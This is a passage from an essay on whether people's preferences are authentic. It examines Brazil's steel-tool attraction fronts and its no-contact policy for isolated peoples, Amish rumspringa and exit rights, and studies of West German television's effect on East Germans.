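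Some people combined parts of both ways of life. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, Vaughan and Richter describe Native Christians who by the 1720s wore English clothes, kept cattle and worked as weavers, blacksmiths and coopers. Most of them still lived in wigwams. A colonial official had earlier recorded that Native Christians on the mainland preferred their traditional houses because they were cheaper, warmer and easier to move, although some of their neighbours had built English ones. These people knew both kinds of house and had practical reasons for their choice, so they meet Mill's conditions better than almost any of the captives. They could also adopt an English plough without joining an English household, though tools can create new needs, especially when they are gifts from people who want something in return.

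## Steel tools and isolated peoples in Brazil

For much of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials used gifts of steel tools to draw isolated peoples out of the forest. They had learned this method from missionaries and called it an attraction front. Officially, a people is isolated if it has no permanent contact with the national population. Many isolated groups know that other ways of life exist and keep away from them.

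### How an attraction front worked

Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How to Court an Isolated Tribe* (2015) describes an early example. In June 1909 a military engineer told his assistant, Severiano Godofredo d'Albuquerque, to pacify the Nambikwara, who lived in the path of a new telegraph line. Albuquerque's men built a small post in Nambikwara territory, planted a garden nearby and let the Nambikwara raid the crops. As the raids became more frequent, the men began leaving out metal tools as well. In August 1910 a chief came to the garden in daylight. Albuquerque embraced him and dressed him and six companions in European clothes.

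Nearly sixty years later, an elderly man called Vitorino Nambikwara told the anthropologist David Price that his people had at first traded woven ornaments and manioc flour for the tools. Before long the newcomers stopped accepting these and wanted physical labour instead. "When we asked for something, we had to work for it," he said. Anyone who refused got no more machetes or axes, and by then people depended on them.

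If Albuquerque had offered axes in return for labour in 1909, the Nambikwara could have compared the offer with the life they already had. Instead, they learned of this condition only after they had come to rely on steel. Vitorino's account is one man's memory, recorded decades afterwards, but it fits the government's aim of using the fronts to secure a settled workforce to build telegraph lines and roads.

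### Wanting an axe and needing one

The wish for a steel axe seems well founded. People in the Amazon cut down trees to collect honey and clear land for gardens, and steel cuts much faster than stone. In Strohmaier and Messerli's terms, the preference is derived, because it is based on things people already wanted.

Groups that avoid outsiders want steel tools too. Brazil Reports' *Protecting the uncontacted* (2025) describes camera-trap photographs from February 2024 that show nine men collecting axes and machetes in the Massaco territory, near the Bolivian border. Staff of FUNAI, the federal agency for indigenous peoples, had left the tools for them. The group is still isolated, though FUNAI has known about it since 1988. The men evidently want the tools but don't want to live with the people who supply them, so the Nambikwara's visits to Albuquerque's garden are poor evidence that they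 wanted a settled life.

The dependence that followed is a separate matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a family rates its life at 10 before the post opens and at 14 once it has free steel axes. At this stage it would give at most 4 points' worth of labour to keep them. Some years later nobody makes stone axes, and life without steel has fallen to 6. The family would now give almost 8 points' worth of labour to keep its steel axes. If the post demands that much, the family's life is worth barely more than 6, so it is worse off than before the post opened, although it took the better option at every step.

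The family's choices show only that it prefers working for axes to having none. To find out whether the post has wronged the family, one has to compare how well it lives now with its starting level of 10.

Dependence alone doesn't prove interference. A diabetic depends on insulin, but its inventors didn't wrong her. The men at the Nambikwara post created a need, controlled the supply and then demanded more in return. If the Nambikwara could have bought axes from rival traders, the post would have had much less power over them. The villager could likewise ask who else can supply her monthly treatment and whether the town can change the terms once she needs it. The town could remove most of the worry by teaching villagers to make the treatment themselves.

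People can also become dependent without anyone planning to exploit them. In *Scientific American*'s "Prime Directive for the Last Americans", the frontiersman Sydney Possuelo mentions the Arara, who were notorious for attacking work crews on the Trans-Amazonian Highway and later became poor peasants living entirely on federal aid. Officials who could foresee this and did nothing to prevent it also wronged people, even if they never meant to profit.

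FUNAI's current gifts are better than Albuquerque's in that FUNAI asks for no labour in return. They may also give isolated people less reason to take tools from a logging camp. But if the Massaco men come to need steel, they will depend on FUNAI for it, and the leader of the expedition there says the agency struggles every year to pay for its work in the territory.

### The change of policy in 1987

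In June 1987 Possuelo organised a FUNAI meeting of the agency's *sertanistas*, the frontiersmen who specialised in first contact. According to Indigenous Peoples in Brazil's *Isolated groups*, they decided that FUNAI should contact a group only if the group was at risk, and should stop making contact to clear land for roads and dams. "Protection fronts", which monitor a territory and try to keep invaders out, replaced attraction fronts.

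The main reason was disease. Isolated people have little or no immunity to common infections, and Pulitzer Center's *Is Brazil Prepared for a 'Decade of Contacts' with Emerging Tribes?* (2015) reports that 50 to 90 percent of some groups died after contact. An anthropologist quoted in Superinteressante's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?* says that half of a people often died in the first year, even when the contact team brought doctors and medicine. The losses listed below were reported by Rainforest Journalism Fund and Indigenous Peoples in Brazil, and some had other causes besides disease.

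| People | Earlier population | Later population |
|---|---|---|
| Nambikwara | About 5,000 (around 1900) | 550 (1969) |
| Cinta-Larga | About 5,000 (1960s) | No more than 1,000 (1986) |
| Waimiri Atroari | About 3,000 | 500 |
| Panará | 400 | 87 |

These deaths show that people who came out of the forest to get an axe were taking a risk they knew nothing about, but not that anyone was mistaken to want one.

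Possuelo also objected to what happened to the survivors. He says that people who had fought him were begging for food and money by the roadside a year later. He wanted isolated groups to decide for themselves whether to make contact. He has also asked why Brazil cannot protect a unique ethnic group as it protects threatened animal species. Conservationists make decisions on behalf of animals, so the comparison fits poorly with Possuelo's best argument, which is that these people can decide for themselves.

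The policy is still in force. FUNAI currently has 114 records of isolated groups, 29 of them confirmed, according to Superinteressante. Brasil 247's *Funai inicia demarcação de terra Kawahiva após espera de quase 30 anos* reports that in 2026 the agency began marking the boundaries of land in Mato Grosso for the Kawahiva, whose existence it had confirmed in 1999. Contacts have continued because some groups leave isolation on their own initiative. According to the Pulitzer Center, FUNAI made contact with five groups between 1987 and 2013, and then three groups initiated contact within about eighteen months.

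### The dispute over controlled contact

In *Protecting isolated tribes*, a June 2015 editorial in *Science*, the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill urged governments to abandon the no-contact policy. They proposed "controlled contact", in which a team of translators and health workers would make a planned approach to a group and stay for more than a year. They argued that isolated populations could not survive in the long term, because miners, loggers and hunters were invading their land and accidental contact would be disastrous. They also thought these groups would be unlikely to choose isolation if they had "full information", meaning that they knew contact would not lead to massacre and enslavement.

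Kim Hill had worked with hunter-gatherers for nearly thirty years. In Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, he notes that formerly isolated people often say they lived apart because they feared outsiders would kill or enslave them. After a peaceful introduction, he says, they tend to appreciate the goods, medical care and company. If he is right, their wish for isolation comes from fear, and removing that fear would let them act on wants they have had all along.

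But the fear may be accurate. Superinteressante reports that loggers and ranchers attacked the Piripkura repeatedly from the 1960s onwards. Three Piripkura survive, and the two who are still isolated remember the killings and refuse to live in a village or town. A team could promise not to hurt them, but it could not promise the same for the loggers.

The testimony also comes only from people who survived contact. The journalist David Hill (2015), in *Scientists Must Let World’s Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions*, points out that the four contacts that Walker and Kim Hill cite as peaceful include one with the Nahua, almost half of whom died within six months. The survivors' appreciation may be sincere, but it has the usual weakness of later endorsement, and few of them could have gone back to their old life. Losing a fear of outsiders might also make people more willing to trade with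 them without making them want to live with them.

Walker and Kim Hill's strongest argument may be that people cannot make an informed choice to refuse medicines and safety they have never heard of. Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* replies that "full information" before first contact is an illusion. People unfamiliar with T-shirts and shorts cannot learn in advance how the economy they are about to join works, or what missionaries and oil companies want from them. This is convincing, but it also implies that their present refusal is only partly informed. David Hill accepts that nobody involved has full information, and concludes that outsiders have no right to assume these groups would choose differently if they had it.

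The dispute is then over who should decide when nobody knows enough. The Forest Peoples Programme thinks the isolated peoples should decide, even though isolation has its own disadvantages. Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* says that initiating contact "must be their choice alone", and that anyone who enters their territory takes that choice away.

Many indigenous people objected too. A platform of indigenous federations in Peru called the proposal arrogant and irresponsible, and said it came from people who thought they should have the final say on how others live. Olímpio Guajajara, whose people live beside isolated Awá in the Brazilian state of Maranhão, said controlled contact would be another genocide. Ten organisations from Brazil, Paraguay and Peru signed Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*. One of them represents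 the Aché of Paraguay. Kim Hill had done much of his work with the Aché, and he and Walker had cited their contact as peaceful. The signature suggests that people can be glad of medicine and still oppose what Walker and Kim Hill proposed, though it doesn't show that most Aché regret contact.

None of these speakers is isolated either, and no isolated group has appointed them to speak for it. Their claim to be heard rests on what contact did to their own communities. They are also more likely than an American anthropologist to live with the results of the next contact.

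The critics agree with Walker and Kim Hill that isolated groups will probably not survive unless governments protect them much better, but disagree about the remedy. David Hill examined the last five sustained contacts with apparently new groups in Peru and found that at most one had begun by accident. In most of the other cases, missionaries, loggers or energy companies had gone looking for the group, and he argues that governments can prevent planned contact more easily than chance encounters. This dispute is about how to keep isolated people alive, and it could be settled without learning what they want.

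### How to tell whether a group wants contact

A team cannot ask the people of an isolated village whether they want contact without making contact. By the time anyone answered, the team would have exposed them to its viruses, clothes and machetes. The villager's council can at least vote without first showing everyone the town.

Outsiders can watch for signs instead. David Hill lists signs of refusal such as crossed spears on a path, sticks across a river and warning arrows. In 2011 a Kawahiva child who saw a FUNAI team shouted a word the group uses for "enemy". On other occasions isolated people have exchanged goods or talked with outsiders, most easily with those whose language they understand. In 2015 Peru made an exception to its no-contact policy for one group of Mashco-Piro because officials judged that they were actively seeking contact (National Geographic, 2015). Local indigenous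 leaders called the exception a dangerous precedent.

When isolated people approach a village, it is harder to tell what they are asking for. ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) reports that about twenty isolated Awá came to the edge of Tawari, a Guajajara village in Maranhão, on 16 November 2026. They took yams back into the forest, and people saw members of the group again over the following days. According to Superinteressante's *O que sabemos sobre o contato de indígenas awás isolados na Amazônia*, the Awá tried to communicate, but they and the villagers did not understand each other's languages. Villagers thought the children and old people looked very thin, though nobody has confirmed malnutrition. In dnoticias.pt's *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (2026), the minister for indigenous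 peoples said the approach might be a cry for help, since loggers and miners can hem isolated groups in. His ministry warned that a brief encounter does not mean the Awá have chosen permanent contact.

The safest conclusion is that the Awá wanted yams. If the government expelled the invaders, game became plentiful again and the Awá still visited Tawari, the visits would be much better evidence that they wanted company or trade. That might take years, but the villagers don't have to wait to feed hungry people.

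A group may also not have a single preference. In June 2014, four young men from a group that FUNAI calls the Xinane entered Simpatia, an Ashaninka village near the border with Peru, and took machetes, metal pots and clothing. As many as sixty people lived in their home village, and nothing suggests that the others had agreed to the visit. In February 2025, according to Barcelos na Net's *Dito & Feito*, a young isolated man came alone to a riverside community in Lábrea to look for fire. A person who makes contact can carry an infection home to everyone he lives with, so his wish for contact cannot count as the others' consent.

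Asking isolated people questions adds much less exposure once they have made contact themselves. FUNAI sent two interpreters to Simpatia because it had worked out that the Xinane probably spoke a language close to theirs. Seven Xinane came to the village, and within a day some were coughing. A doctor treated them and asked them to come back with their families for vaccinations, and 34 people did. Their return is better evidence of what they wanted than the first visit, because they had been through an illness and could have stayed away. It still does not show what they would have wanted if they had felt safe, since they told the interpreters that they had survived a violent attack in Peru, and the government base where they were vaccinated also offered protection.

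Isolated people can also learn about outsiders by watching them. According to the Pulitzer Center, people in recently settled communities have described watching their neighbours carefully before making contact, sometimes learning their names. A no-contact policy leaves isolated people free to watch, whereas the council's wall in the earlier example would stop the villager from looking at the town. But they can learn what an axe does this way without learning what its owner will want in exchange for the next one.

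### If contact did no harm

If vaccines worked perfectly and nobody could take an isolated group's land, many of the objections to controlled contact would disappear. Those objections are to killing and robbing people, and they would be just as strong if contact changed nobody's preferences. Walker and Kim Hill's warning about disastrous accidental contact would also lose most of its force.

The objection about who decides would remain, because a team that arrived uninvited would still have ended a group's isolation without its agreement and could not restore it by leaving. In *Isolated tribes*, a letter to *Science*, Feather (2015) relies heavily on the threat from oil companies and loggers, but makes the separate point that the people themselves should decide whether, when and how contact happens.

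Dependence would also remain a worry, because even a healthy family on its own land can come to need steel from a single supplier. The anthropologist John Bodley, in a letter printed beside Feather's, adds that contact could mean joining the global poor. Walker and Kim Hill's plan provides for a medical team, but a newly contacted family would also need a way to earn a living that did not leave it at the bottom of Brazilian society.

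If contact carried no risk of infection, however, it would be harder to justify leaving isolated groups uninformed. A mother whose child had died of a curable disease could fairly ask why people who knew the cure had stayed away. A government might then have a duty to tell these groups that help exists, perhaps through neighbours who speak a related language, while leaving them free to ignore it.

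It should also ensure that accepting help does not commit anyone to accepting the rest. Orundellico could return home from England and live much as he had before, and Amish adolescents can see some of the outside world before deciding whether to join the church. The Nambikwara had no comparable trial period, because the post began to require labour in exchange for tools only after they had come to rely on them.

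## Amish adolescents who see the outside world before joining

The Amish are a Christian people who live mainly in rural Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana. According to Elizabethtown College's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most Amish groups travel locally by horse and buggy, take no electricity from public lines, and end schooling after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Young people become members of the church only by baptism, usually between 18 and 21, and their community regards this as a decision for life. Before they decide, they have a few years to see life outside the community.

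### How much they see

The Amish call these years rumspringa, which means "running around" in their German dialect. They begin at about sixteen and usually end with marriage. Willingham says in *What people get wrong about Rumspringa, the Amish rite of passage* that most outsiders picture a wild time in which teenagers try out modern vices. A 1998 drug case and Lucy Walker's documentary *Devil's Playground* (2002) encouraged this picture.

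For most young people, rumspringa mainly means spending weekends with friends. Elizabethtown College says the wild version is almost unknown in some smaller settlements, and many New Order Amish groups suppress the practice. *Rumspringa perpetual spring break* (2015) describes adult-supervised youth groups, which began in Holmes County, Ohio, and spread to Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, after the drug arrests. Most Amish adults say young people behave more decently now than they themselves did, though parents don't always know what teenagers do. At the other extreme, a young man may take a job at McDonald's and keep a used car behind the family barn.

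Exposure during rumspringa varies widely, and even the wilder kind gives an unrepresentative sample of modern life. A girl can spend two years of Saturday nights drinking in a friend's car without learning what it is like to train as a nurse or have colleagues who are not Amish. If parties are most of what she sees, she may reject the outside world for reasons that apply only to its parties. This resembles the village council's trick of scheduling school trips for days when the town is at its worst, except that nobody has to arrange it.

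### Who stays and who leaves

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that North America has 421,200 Amish and that at least 85 percent of Amish children join the church as young adults. Cory Anderson, a demographer whose data cover roughly 90 percent of the Amish population, also put the figure at about 85 percent in an interview with Penn State. He thinks even fewer have left in recent years.

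Leaving the Amish used to be more common. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) used a 1993 directory to find out what had become of the adult children of families in the Geauga settlement in Ohio.

| Born | Men no longer Amish | Women no longer Amish |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–1947 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–1957 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–1967 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

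These figures may be slightly too high, because they include some people who may have been living in another Amish settlement but whose parents gave no information. A few of the youngest group may have left after 1993. But the fall is large, and it happened while young people were meeting more outsiders. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of household heads in Geauga who farmed fell from 31 to 17 percent as men took jobs in factories and construction.

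Greksa and Korbin suggest that greater contact with the outside world may have helped young people judge the good and bad sides of both lives, which would have made staying a better-informed choice. They also suggest that the outside world changed faster than the Amish did, so the two became more different. That explanation is less reassuring, since young people may stay Amish because the outside world has become too strange to enter.

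Some evidence supports the second explanation. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that fewer than 6 percent of children leave the more traditional families, compared with about half in the most progressive ones. The sociologist Donald Kraybill explains that traditional families live in more secluded places, where the outside world can seem distant and intimidating, while for children of progressive families leaving is less of a change. If he is right, a high retention rate partly reflects how hard it is to leave. The report is brief and undated, so its figures are only a rough guide.

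In Geauga, the best predictor of leaving was having a brother or sister who had left. Among second to seventh children, between 24 and 39 percent left if their next older sibling had left, compared with between 2 and 6 percent if not. An older sibling can tell a younger one what life outside is like, and can perhaps offer a place to stay. Greksa and Korbin point out that both siblings may also be reacting to the same home. Most of those whose next older sibling had left still stayed, so having no one to turn to outside cannot fully explain why people stay.

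Children of factory and construction workers were no more likely to leave than children of farmers, although many people had expected a father's work to matter more. An earlier study of the Lancaster settlement, however, found that non-farmers' children were 5.7 times as likely to leave, and attributed this to farmers having saved enough to help their children buy land. A young man who stays because his father can help him buy a farm has a good reason to stay, but his choice is weak evidence of how he would rank the two lives if he could have a farm in either.

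Amish America's *The ex-Amish community* cites research in Holmes County that found people leave the Amish mainly because they want either fewer restrictions or a more intense religious life. Someone who leaves for religious reasons may have no interest in cars or television.

Almost no outsiders join the Amish. Anderson's study found only 154 who had done so over the past 70 or 80 years, and Amish America's *Study*, an article about the same research, adds that many of them later left. The Amish don't look for converts, and anyone who joins has to learn the dialect, so the number doesn't reliably show how many outsiders would prefer Amish life. Still, if most Amish children prefer Amish life and hardly anyone else does, the preference must depend a great deal on growing up with it. Outsiders' preference for electricity depends on their upbringing in the same way, so this doesn't make the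 Amish preference any less their own.

### The right to be asked, and the right to an open future

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned how much exposure to the outside world a state could require. Wisconsin made children attend school until they were sixteen. Jonas Yoder and two other fathers kept their children at home after the eighth grade, and a county court fined them five dollars each. The Amish objected that high school taught competition and worldly success, and took children away from their community just when they needed to learn its skills and acquire its faith. The anthropologist John Hostetler testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Amish church community in the United States.

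The Court ruled for the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. It gave weight to the practical training Amish children receive at home, and to the fact that the state required only one or two more years of school than the Amish already accepted. Justice White agreed but called the question close. He thought some children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, and that the state could legitimately prepare them for a life other than the one they had known. He joined the majority partly because Wisconsin had not shown that children who left school at fourteen could not acquire academic skills later.

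Justice Douglas dissented in part because two of the three children, Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy, had not testified about their own views. He accepted the result in the case of Frieda Yoder's father because Frieda, who was fifteen, had testified that she opposed high school because of her own religious views. Douglas thought that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that the student's judgment was the essential one.

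He was right that the silence of two teenagers is not consent, but a hearing would not have shown whether their preferences were authentic. Frieda answered questions about a kind of school she had never attended, while her father was on trial. Her answer deserves respect because it was hers to give, but it is weak evidence of what she would have wanted after a year of high school.

In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults can violate some rights before a child is old enough to use them. Someone who crippled a baby, for example, would already have violated its future right to walk down the street. Feinberg thought that parents could close off a child's future in a similar way by giving her an education that fits her for only one kind of life. On this view, being free to leave her community at eighteen is not enough for a young woman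 if her schooling has already ruled out most of the lives she might leave for.

Every upbringing closes off some futures, which is a difficulty for the open-future argument. The Amish told the Court that adolescents have to learn to enjoy physical labour, and two years in a classroom might make it harder for a boy to become a contented farmer. Missing school is arguably worse because it rules out more occupations, but White's point that a twenty-year-old can go back to school reduces the difference. The argument therefore supports giving every child enough skills to start again more convincingly than it supports keeping all futures equally open, which no parent can do.

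### Whether leaving is a real option

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas requires much less in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He thinks a group may live by its own rules, including illiberal ones, as long as its members are free to leave and can enter a wider society. A person may lose a great deal by leaving, but in his view that does not make her unfree. He also thinks the state need not educate children to question their community.

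Susan Moller Okin had argued against this view in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002). She said that in many patriarchal groups, girls get less education, learn to think of themselves as subordinate and marry early, so the people with most reason to leave are often the least able to. The Amish figures don't show whether this is true of them. In Geauga, 8.0 percent of daughters and 8.5 percent of sons were no longer Amish, but in another large settlement men were about twice as likely as women to leave. Even equal rates wouldn't show that women were as free to leave as men, because more women than men might have wanted to. Timing probably matters more. The Amish marry at an average age of about 21, and Anderson found that the typical woman has about six children, so within a few years of her decision she may have a family to take with her or leave behind.

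Leaving has much heavier consequences after baptism. The church does not shun people who leave before baptism, because they have broken no vow, though they can expect less contact with their families and less help. If a baptised member breaks the rules and refuses to confess, the church excommunicates and shuns her. Jameson Wetmore, a social researcher who has studied the Amish, told Quartz that nobody in the community may ever speak to a shunned member again. Elizabethtown College describes milder and more varied practices, such as not eating at the same table, and says she can return if she confesses.

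Families can also put pressure on young people who have made no promise to the church. The Vindicator's *Amish youths rebel but return* describes a custom among the very conservative Swartzentruber Amish. If a young person moves out during rumspringa, the family still sets his place three times a day and leaves his chair empty. It would be strange to call this interference, since the empty chair truthfully shows him what his leaving means to them. Shunning is different because the church creates the loss to bring the person back. An adult who accepts that penalty in advance may be binding herself against later temptation, as Odysseus did, but her acceptance counts for less if she was nineteen and had little idea what she was giving up.

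Mazie (2005), in *Consenting Adults?*, uses rumspringa to criticise both sides of this debate. He credits the Amish with requiring express consent, whereas most societies assume consent. But he argues that liberals who stress toleration greatly underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires, while liberals who stress autonomy don't appreciate how much the state would have to intervene to provide one. He concludes that the right of exit is a poor test of whether a liberal state should accommodate a minority. It also seems a poor test of authenticity, because a woman may love her life wholeheartedly even if she could never have managed outside, or may stay only because she is afraid of her father even if she has a degree and savings.

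### What a trial would need

On Frankfurt's account, a trial period makes no difference, since a woman who wholeheartedly wants Amish life has an authentic preference whether or not she has ever seen anything else. A trial matters more on accounts that consider how she came to want that life, because it gives her experience on which to base her own judgment. How much it helps depends on what she learns. To learn much about an outside life, she would need to spend some ordinary working months living it among people who like it.

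She would also need skills for both lives. Amish teenagers learn a trade early, and a carpenter can find work anywhere, but people who leave often struggle with basic things like renting a flat or getting a driving licence. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* proposes supplementing the right of exit with "entrance paths" into general society, aimed at adults rather than children. These could include evening classes and a small loan. This would avoid much of the conflict in *Yoder*, since no parent would have to send a child to high school. The help would come late for someone who already wanted to be a doctor at fourteen. But it would benefit those who stay as well as those who leave, because a woman who knows she could manage outside has more reason to believe that she stays because she wants to.

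The last requirement is a way back, and rumspringa provides this in only one direction. A boy who dislikes the outside world can come home and join the church, but if he leaves after baptism, he faces shunning. Someone who is unsure therefore has a reason to postpone baptism, though waiting won't show him what full membership is like. A fairer arrangement might let new members leave without penalty for the first few years. The church could object that a trial period would weaken the vow, which is a serious objection if commitment is part of what makes the life worth having.

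The villager faces the opposite danger. She can enter the town easily, but she gradually loses the ability to return home as her seed stock dies and her treatment continues. In both cases, whoever runs the trial can influence its result by making one mistake easier to correct than the other.

A community may also offer the choice because it helps to keep members. Elizabethtown College suggests that knowing they had a choice probably makes members more willing to obey the church. The choice can still be genuine, but feeling that they chose freely is no substitute for having had a real alternative.

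### Chainsaws and television

After baptism, adults go on deciding together how much of the outside world to let in. Wetmore gives the example of a man who is tired of his axe and starts using a chainsaw. His neighbours may give him stern looks, but no rule forbids it yet. The district meets every six months to discuss whether the new tool would be good for the community, and can then accept or reject it. When milk safety rules began to require refrigeration, some districts gave up selling milk and made cheese. Others installed propane coolers, which kept them off the electricity grid, and arranged for dairies to collect on Saturdays so that nobody had to work on Sunday.

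The Amish also use hospitals, and many accept lifts in other people's cars. They depend on outsiders for these things, but they have usually been able to choose the terms.

The Amish refuse to own cars because a car makes it easy to leave the neighbourhood. Their objection to television is closer to the villager's case. According to Wetmore, they see it as a "one-way conduit" that would bring another society into their living rooms. Unlike a chainsaw, a television would show a family every evening how other people live and what they own. The rule against it is thus an attempt to keep members' wants from changing by limiting what they see.

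The Amish decide whether to adopt a technology by observing neighbours who use it. Wetmore asked one man why his people did without cars. The man asked whether Wetmore knew the names of his own neighbours, and Wetmore admitted that he didn't. Observing neighbours is a sensible way to learn about a technology without becoming dependent on it, but it reveals some effects better than others. An Amish farmer can easily notice that his neighbour stays indoors in the evening, but can less easily tell what the neighbour gets from watching television.

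When an adult who joined knowing the rule and still supports it refuses television, she is taking part in a collective form of character planning. She knows that watching might change what she wants, and she prefers to avoid that change. Her children had no say, so for them the same rule works more like the council's wall around the village. The church can answer that every parent decides what small children may watch, but this answer weakens as the children approach the age when they have to choose whether to join.

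Smartphones make the rule harder to keep. *Rumspringa perpetual spring break* reports that in 2015 Amish bishops and parents worried most about the growing number of young people who owned smartphones and regularly used them to go online. A teenager with a phone can see more of the outside world at home than her grandparents saw during Rumspringa.

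## West German television in East Germany

Most East Germans could receive West Germany's main public channels, ARD and ZDF, which broadcast from powerful masts along the border and in West Berlin. In 1961, after building the Berlin Wall, the East German authorities tried tearing down roof aerials that pointed west. This was so unpopular that they gave up, and they did not jam the television signal either.

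About a tenth of East Germans could not receive West German television. Those in the north-east lived too far from the transmitters, and those in the south-east lived behind hills that blocked the signal. The best-known area without reception was around Dresden in the Elbe valley, which people called the "valley of the clueless". In a survey from the winter of 1988–89, about 68 percent of respondents in the Dresden district said they never watched Western television, while 66 percent of those in districts with reception said they watched it every day.

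Bursztyn and Cantoni, in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, treat access to West German television as a natural experiment, in which something outside anyone's control divides similar people into groups much as a lottery would. For decades, one group of East Germans saw a richer society on television in the evenings, while the other group, which also had plenty of television sets, received only East German state channels.

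### What has to hold

The comparison shows the effect of television only if the two groups of districts were otherwise alike. In 1955, when few people owned a set, shops sold goods worth 1,691 marks per person in the districts that would later have good reception and 1,694 marks in the others. In 1990 the two groups had 237.4 and 237.6 cars per thousand people. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) also reports that Dresden voted much like other districts in the state elections of 1946. These similarities are reassuring, but the group without reception contains only three districts, so statistical tests could easily miss a real difference.

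The comparison also assumes that people did not move house to get better television. Hardly anyone in East Germany moved, because housing was scarce and the state allocated labour. Moves after the Wall fell are a bigger worry. From 1991 to 1993, people left the two areas for West Germany at nearly the same rate. But most of the emigration was in 1989 and 1990, and Bursztyn and Cantoni have no county figures for those years.

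Finally, differences in what people bought must reflect what they wanted rather than what the shops stocked. In 1993 the two areas had about the same number of supermarkets and other shops per person. Distance from West Germany did not explain the differences in spending either.

### More soap, but no spending spree

In 1949 the economist James Duesenberry argued that people who keep seeing better goods than their own become dissatisfied and spend more. Economists call this the demonstration effect. In 1953 Ragnar Nurkse extended the idea to countries. He thought people in poor countries would see how people in rich ones lived, want the same things and save less. If so, East Germans who had watched Western television for decades should have been especially eager to spend once Western goods reached their shops in 1990.

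Bursztyn and Cantoni looked for effects of West German television in a government survey of household spending. The 1993 wave covered 9,305 East German households, 1,270 of them in areas that had been without reception. Households in the exposed areas spent 0.8 percent less in total, a difference that could be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 1.5 percent. There was also no clear difference in saving or borrowing.

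The two groups did spend their money on different things. Bursztyn and Cantoni sorted purchases into eleven categories and counted how many minutes a day ARD had advertised each one during the 1980s. Food and drink had almost seven minutes, body and mouth care almost three, and clothing eight seconds. In simplified notation, they then estimated

ln(1 + spending) = *a* + *bA* + *cT* + *d*(*T* × *A*)

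where *A* is the daily minutes of advertising for a category, and *T* is 1 for a household in an area that had reception and 0 for any other. The important number is *d*, which measures how much the gap between the two groups changes with each extra minute of advertising. In 1993 it was about 0.015, so each minute raised spending in the exposed areas by about 1.5 percent compared with the others.

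For body care, this comes to about 4.4 percent. But that figure is relative to goods with no advertising, and the exposed households seem to have spent about 9 percent less on those goods (the value of *c*, which is imprecise). They moved money towards the advertised categories without spending more overall.

By 1998, *d* had fallen to about a seventh of its earlier size and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The 1993 result holds under several changes in method, such as including East Berlin and redrawing the line between the two areas. It disappears when Bursztyn and Cantoni look only at places where the signal was very close to the reception threshold, probably because few people on either side of that line could watch regularly. In a somewhat wider band, a smaller effect is still detectable in 1998, so the difference may not have disappeared entirely by then.

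### Wanting more and being more content

Viewers may have wanted more than other people even though their spending did not rise more. Perhaps they could not afford to spend more, or had wanted more in 1990 but no longer did by 1993. The survey from the winter of 1988–89 provides earlier evidence about wants. East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research questioned 3,564 people, with an average age of 23, in eight districts. They filled in unmarked forms and dropped them into a sealed urn, so they had some reason to answer honestly.

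Hyll and Schneider (2013), in *Der Einfluss des Fernsehkonsums auf unsere Präferenzen*, measured material aspirations from answers to questions such as how important it was to acquire a house or an expensive car. They estimate that watching Western television every day, compared with never watching it, raised the chance of having high material aspirations from 9 to 14 percent. In surveys from the early 1970s, when Western television was less widespread, they found no difference in income aspirations between regions. This is the best evidence here for the first half of the demonstration effect, that seeing more makes people want more. But 86 percent of daily viewers did not have high aspirations by this measure. Some of the viewers with high aspirations may have had a counteradaptive preference, since nobody in East Germany could simply buy what the advertisements showed.

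In Hyll and Schneider's view, life satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they want. Viewers of West German television should then have been less content with East Germany, but Kern and Hainmueller found that they were more content, using what appears to be the same survey.

Kern and Hainmueller compared districts because comparing viewers directly with non-viewers would be misleading, since discontented people may have been keener to watch. They then adjusted for how many people in each district had watched. In round numbers, if viewing was 60 percentage points more common outside Dresden, average support for the regime was 0.12 points higher there, and television caused the whole difference, then watching it raised support by 0.12 ÷ 0.6, or 0.2 points. After allowing for people's backgrounds, Kern and Hainmueller estimated an increase of between 0.19 and 0.26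 points on a four-point scale. People answered questions such as how attached they felt to East Germany and whether the state used its power in ways they agreed with.

One possible explanation is that Western news about unemployment and drug abuse put viewers off capitalism. Viewers did feel slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference could be due to chance. Kern and Hainmueller found stronger evidence that Western television made life in East Germany less dull. Western television raised people's satisfaction with their leisure options by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

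So the two studies need not contradict each other. A young man in Leipzig could want a sports car because of what he saw on television and still enjoy his evenings more than his cousin in Dresden did. Together the studies contradict the assumption that someone who wants more must be less content with her life as a whole. The villager might want more things after an open day and still find village life easier to bear, because she has somewhere interesting to go at weekends. But both studies rely heavily on Dresden as the place without reception, so anything else unusual about Dresden could have affected either result.

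Television might also have changed political views by exposing lies. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019) starts from the expectation that censorship will backfire when foreign broadcasts help people recognise false reports in state media. That may well have happened to some viewers, and Kern and Hainmueller's estimate would not show it, because it measures only the net effect. But Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, found no evidence that Western television played an important part in mobilising the protests that preceded the fall of the regime.

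### Facts, tastes and standards

These results have at least three possible explanations. Viewers may have learned what was available, acquired new tastes, or started to judge their own lives by a higher standard.

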